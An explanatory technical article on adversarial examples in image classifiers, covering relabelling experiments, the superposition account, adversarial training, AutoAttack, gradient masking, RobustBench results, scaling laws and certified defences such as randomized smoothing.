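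Suppose images of one class are brighter by 0.01 at half of their 3,072 values and darker by 0.01 at the rest, and the other class has the reverse pattern. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value hides the pattern from people. Adding up all the values with the right signs gives a signal about 5.5 times the noise, so a linear classifier would make about one error in 70 million images. Changing each value by 0.01, or about two and a half 8-bit brightness steps, is enough to take a typical image to the boundary, and twice that reverses the pattern. The classifier would be accurate but fragile, without any overfitting.

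The relabelling experiment tests whether real perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (the next class in the list).
3. Perturb the image towards that class with 100 gradient steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Store the perturbed image under the target class. To a person, the label now looks wrong.
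5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the stronger evidence. Every training picture of a cat has the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible object would be wrong on nearly every test image. The trained network was right on 43.7 per cent of test images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and it could have learned the correct association only from the perturbations.

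Ilyas and colleagues also removed fragile patterns from the training set. They adjusted unrelated photographs until an adversarially trained network responded to each one as it did to a chosen training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new images was 85.4 per cent accurate, and 48.2 per cent accurate under attack at a length of 0.25. A network trained in the ordinary way on the original images was 95.25 per cent accurate, and 4.49 per cent accurate under the same attack. Changing only the data therefore made a network much more robust, which is hard to explain if the fault lies only in the architecture or the training algorithm. Gao and colleagues object that stronger attacks in later work broke networks trained on supposedly robust features.

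### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether faint traces of visible features could explain the results. A linear classifier that used only ten robust features reached 23.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 after training on the images with random targets. Goh compares this with 88 per cent, which is the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent. After training on the images with the fixed rule, the same classifier reached 6.81 per cent, below chance. Leakage may therefore explain a good part of the random-target result, but there is no sign of it in the fixed-rule result.

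In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made perturbations that fool one network and teach another nothing. The attack pushes the chosen network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks correct. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Fools the chosen network | Fools a new network | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
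|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two columns describe networks trained on the relabelled images. With the modified attack, the network learned to call every cat by the next class's name, as a person would have. So both kinds of perturbation exist around the same images, and which kind an experimenter finds depends on the search method. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

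Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns, in which a network tells all-black images from all-white ones. The images have a little pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image with changes of 0.01.

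Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept these results in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs won't remove those that do. They also point out that the perturbations that taught nothing were the ones that didn't transfer, which their account predicts if networks share useful patterns but not bugs. Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was just copying the first one's rule. Engstrom and colleagues answer that this restates their own hypothesis, because a copied rule works on new photographs only if the patterns in it are useful.

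The account predicts that many images and networks share adversarial directions, as Jetley and colleagues found, but it doesn't by itself predict how many there are. If every pattern were a weighted sum of pixel values, and the class scores were weighted sums of patterns, all the boundaries would be flat and greedy search would find at most nine directions in CIFAR-10, no matter how many fragile patterns there were. A count of 50 requires patterns that respond non-linearly to pixels.

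### Features that share directions

Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. They can do this through superposition, which means giving features directions that overlap slightly. The overlaps seldom matter if few features are active at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that attackers exploit the overlaps by making small changes to many features together.

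Suppose the network's reading of one feature also includes a tenth of the value of each of 400 other features. A perturbation that changes each of those 400 by 0.05, in whichever direction raises the reading, has a total length of 1 and raises the reading by 2. Without this overlap, a perturbation of length 1 could raise the reading by at most 1, and only by changing the feature itself. The perturbation spread across 400 features would look meaningless because each feature changes only slightly and none has to be related to the target class.

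The 2025 paper varied how often features were active in small artificial networks. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a sharp dip when pairs of features shared a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, for perturbations up to a tenth of the average input's length. It also reports that vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with an estimate of features per dimension, and that this estimate fell under adversarial training.

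Changing how often features are active can affect a network in other ways, so these experiments don't completely isolate the effect of superposition. The review also cautions that a formula for the attack doesn't establish superposition as the cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extended the work to vision transformers and found that correlations between features in the data shape how the features overlap in the network, which in turn affects its vulnerability. That could explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would develop similar overlaps. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but hasn't been shown to be necessary.

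### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together. For example, tilted boundaries and useful but fragile patterns are nearly the same geometrically. In the example with the score a + 10b, the tilt is overfitting if b never differs between the classes, but it makes the classifier more accurate if b differs by a tiny, reliable amount. Networks may store fragile patterns in superposition, and random starting weights may add steepness that training never removes. Nakkiran's results show that bugs and useful patterns coexist around the same images.

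The bound for the cube doesn't show that concentration of measure makes errors inevitable for photographs, because photographs violate its density assumption. And if changing only the training images raises accuracy under attack from 4.49 to 48.2 per cent, then fragility depends on the training data, contrary to what Gao and colleagues suggest.

Several experiments would help to separate the rest:

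| Experiment | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb images along only their 1st, 10th or 50th orthogonal direction, relabel them by the fixed rule and train a new network on each set | High accuracy on true labels: the direction carries useful patterns | Accuracy below chance: the direction is a bug or leads off the data |
| Measure how much of each perturbation lies along directions in which similar photographs vary | Almost none: supports codimension, tilting or dimples | A large share: errors also lie among realistic images, as on the spheres |
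| Count directions in the same network before and after training | Similar counts and distances: the architecture and starting weights are enough | Many more directions after training: learning bends the boundary |
| Make a network store more features without changing how well each predicts the class | Vulnerability rises: supports superposition | No change: the patterns themselves matter more than their storage |

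Relabelling would be the most direct test of the 50 directions around a CIFAR-10 image. Ilyas and colleagues let the attack choose its own direction, so their accuracies are for the perturbations that are easiest to find. The later orthogonal directions could be equally useful patterns or mostly bugs.

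## Images with no adversarial direction within the budget

An image has no adversarial direction if the decision boundary is further away than the perturbation budget in every direction. The cone around the perpendicular is then empty, greedy search finds nothing, and the classifier mislabels no image file within the budget, so every way of counting gives zero. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial direction within the budget. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, standard models have a robust accuracy close to zero.

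### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that

minimise the average, over training images, of [the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε].

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

The toy classifier of two-pixel images illustrates one training step. For an image with pixel values (a, b), its score for "light" minus its score for "dark" is 3a + 4b − 3. The image in this example is (0.5, 0.5), its correct label is "light", and each pixel may change by up to 0.1.

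1. Find the worst perturbation. Both weights are positive, so darkening both pixels by 0.1 does the most damage. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.2, and the label becomes "dark".
2. Calculate the loss at the perturbed image, using the correct label. The classifier's confidence in "light" is 45 per cent, so the loss is about 0.80.
3. Move the weights and the constant along the gradient that lowers this loss. With a step size of 1, the score becomes 3.22a + 4.22b − 2.45.
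4. Throw the perturbation away. The weights have changed, so the next step needs a new one.

The same darkening now leaves a score of 0.53, and the image no longer has an adversarial direction within the budget. Its ℓ∞ boundary distance has risen from 0.071 to 0.171, mostly because the change in the constant moved the whole boundary towards darker images. With a full training set, dark images would move the boundary back, and training would have to place it far from both classes.

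In a deep network, the inner maximum is only approximate. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) started from a random point within the 8/255 budget and took ten gradient steps of 2/255, enough in total to cross the whole cube of allowed images. Each training step therefore took about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

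Adversarial training leaves the boundary flatter and further from the images, but Paiton and colleagues still found 50 adversarial directions around each one.

### What a failed attack shows

One successful perturbation proves that an image has an adversarial direction, but an attack can fail to find one that exists. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy, as the 20-step attack did for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

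Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make these bounds tighter and easier to compare. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- two forms of projected gradient ascent, which adjust their own step size and use different losses;
- FAB, which looks for a short perturbation that crosses the boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients.

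The attack's settings are fixed, so researchers can't make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their robustness to AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, which can outperform AutoAttack. Talluri cites a later method that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

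A zero count also applies only to the budget the researchers tested. A classifier can give an image the same label under every change of up to 8/255 per value and still change the label when a single pixel changes a lot. Another study that Talluri cites tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing.

### Gradient masking

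Many defences have looked robust because they stopped attacks from finding the boundary, even though the boundary had not moved. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the gradient at an image no longer points towards nearby errors.

A small ripple in the score can reverse the gradient while barely moving the boundary. Suppose the score along some line is x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which is negative at about 47 per cent of points, so the gradient there points the wrong way. Defensive distillation also made gradients unreliable, because it made the gradients of the confidences round to zero. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke seven newly published defences that had this kind of fault.

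A more recent case is the multi-resolution defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed. It has three parts:

- The network receives four versions of each image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes.
- Simple classifiers read a prediction from many of the network's layers. An attack on the last layer mostly leaves the earlier layers' predictions intact.
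- A rule named CrossMax combines the predictions. It rescales the scores and then takes, for each class, the third-highest score across layers, so one very confident layer can't decide the result.

The best version without adversarial training scored about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With light adversarial training, the figures were 78 and 51 per cent, which would have been records. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the margin of error for the 72 per cent figure is about eight percentage points. Perturbations made for these networks also looked like the target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of robustness.

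Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and tested it on 100 images per dataset, also at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
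| With gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The fourth row shows that CrossMax obscured the gradient. Perturbations made for a copy of the defence that averaged the layers' scores worked better against the original than perturbations made for the original.

An existing check would have revealed the problem. It involves retraining the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the original attack. The attack should find all of these examples, but it found only 60 per cent.

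Zhang and colleagues didn't test the largest versions or those with adversarial training, because the code for those versions wasn't public. Fort found a bug that had allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget in their first report. The corrected results still show that most of the measured robustness came from gradient masking, and that perturbations can resemble the target class without the network being robust.

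### How many images resist the best attacks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading RobustBench entries as of July 2026. All four come from the same research group, and the leaderboard has no model newer than 2024. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correctly classified images for which AutoAttack found no adversarial example.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy, unmodified images | Robust accuracy | Share of correct images that resist |
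|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 78.8% |

For the first model, about 75 of every 100 CIFAR-10 images have no known adversarial direction within the budget, 18 have at least one, and the model misclassifies 6 even without a perturbation.

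Progress has been slow, with five years of work adding about 16 percentage points to the 59.53 per cent that a 2019 model in the RobustBench collection scored on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Robust models also misclassify more unmodified images than standard models do. In Bunzel's comparison, the best standard models are 99.5 per cent accurate on unmodified images from CIFAR-10 and 91 per cent on those from ImageNet.

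Some published results are higher than the leaderboard's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0 per cent on ImageNet at 4/255 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, using a model with a billion weights trained on about a billion images. They saved computing time by training mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54 per cent on ImageNet under AutoAttack, though its abstract doesn't state the budget.

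*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports the highest recent figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 76.63 per cent. Its defence uses randomness and no adversarial training. It was tested with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also used, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. Zhang and colleagues found that their own attack kept improving up to about 100 draws. The 76.63 per cent is therefore a less secure bound than the 75.28 per cent of the adversarially trained model, whose gradients are easier for an attack to follow.

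Training data could also inflate the scores. The leading CIFAR-10 models are trained on huge numbers of synthetic images. Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether these images are similar enough to the test images to give the models an unfair advantage.

### Could more training reach 100 per cent?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas for how the loss under attack falls with scale. With synthetic images as good as real ones, the simplest of these is

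loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The formulas were useful at realistic scales. According to them, the previous record holder had too many weights for its training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same computing power, scored about one percentage point higher. A larger run reached 73.71 per cent, a record at the time.

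The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. They imply that matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to reach 73.71 per cent, so the exact limit is uncertain. The prediction also assumes the same kind of network and training method, and a better method could have a different limit.

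To find out why some error might remain, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people labelled the perturbed versions and then the originals, and their accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the perturbed ones. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46 per cent.

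The researchers judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. An image counted as valid if at least two of four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The rest were too ambiguous to label. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent and the estimated accuracy for people rises to 96.46 per cent.

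All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact figures need to be confirmed in a larger study. The match between people's 90 per cent and the predicted limit for networks may also be partly a coincidence, because the perturbations were designed to fool one network, and a different network would have produced a different set of invalid images. But the basic finding agrees with the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, in which perturbations from robust networks changed what people saw.

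This makes 100 per cent robust accuracy a doubtful target at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues call perfect robustness impossible, but their evidence doesn't quite show this. A classifier could in principle keep every original label, as long as no two test images of different classes are within 16/255 of each other. It would then call some pictures horses when people see something else, and those labels would be mistakes under the error-region definition. A better test would leave out invalid images or use a smaller budget.

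### Vision-language models

General-purpose models that describe pictures in words are also vulnerable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used CLIP models to make perturbations that transferred to large vision-language models, including GPT-4. Researchers were still actively studying such attacks in 2026, with budgets of 8 and 16 steps.

In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly labelled 44.12 per cent of the 2,629 perturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with an average of about 64 per cent for the three people. The perturbations were made for a different network, so an attack aimed at GPT-4 might have lowered its score further. However, the images were tiny and had already fooled one network, and the study gives no score for GPT-4 on the originals, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the perturbations.

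Defences for smaller models of this type leave many errors. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 68.93 per cent on photographs of cat and dog breeds, under AutoAttack at 4/255. The remaining 31 per cent includes photographs that the model misclassifies even without an attack. These results show that the problem extends beyond ordinary classifiers, but they don't measure how often the largest current models would fail.

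### Proving that the count is zero

A proof has to cover every perturbation within the budget, including those that no attack would find. Such a proof is easy for the toy classifier with the score 3a + 4b − 3. If each pixel of the image (0.5, 0.5) can change by up to 0.05, both values stay between 0.45 and 0.55, and the score stays between 0.15 and 0.85. The score never reaches zero, so the image has no adversarial direction within that budget.

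The same method works layer by layer in a deep network, but the ranges quickly become too wide. The calculation for each layer has to allow for the worst value of every input at once, even when no single image could produce all of those values. The final range may then include a wrong label even though no perturbation leads to one, so a failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the share of images with a proof and the share that survive attack. Verification programs can also have bugs, and Talluri cites a test that exposed some in three established verifiers.

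Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, avoids following the network's layers. It builds a new classifier from an existing network. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, labels each copy with the network, and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the new classifier's label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

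R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof depends on finding the worst possible case. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some copies may leave the winning label's region. For a given p, the most copies leave if the region has a flat boundary and the image moves straight towards it. The image then starts σΦ⁻¹(p) from that boundary. After it has moved a distance t, the share with the original label is

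Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

which stays above one half until t reaches R. For any other shape or direction, the share falls no faster.

Ford and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but their estimate assumes the boundary is flat. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance whatever the shape of the network's own boundary.

The guarantee applies to perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to about 5/255 per value, but not the usual 8/255. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the same radius is too small to cover a change of 1/255 in every value. With σ = 0.5, covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require the network to give the same label to 99.975 per cent of the noisy copies.

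Recognising the noisy images is difficult because a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the range from black to full intensity. A network that has to recognise such images usually loses accuracy on clean ones. Less noise makes recognition easier but shortens the radius for the same p.

Experimenters estimate p from a sample because they cannot test every noisy copy. Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 predictions per image as a typical number. If all 1,000 agree, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. Raising the radius to 1.91 takes 100,000 unanimous predictions. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the experimenter chooses in advance, and producing it takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as a single prediction.

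A correct certificate guarantees only that the classifier's label stays the same within the certified radius. If the classifier mislabels the original image, it keeps that wrong label throughout the radius. If a perturbation within the radius makes a horse look like a deer to people, the classifier will still label it a horse.
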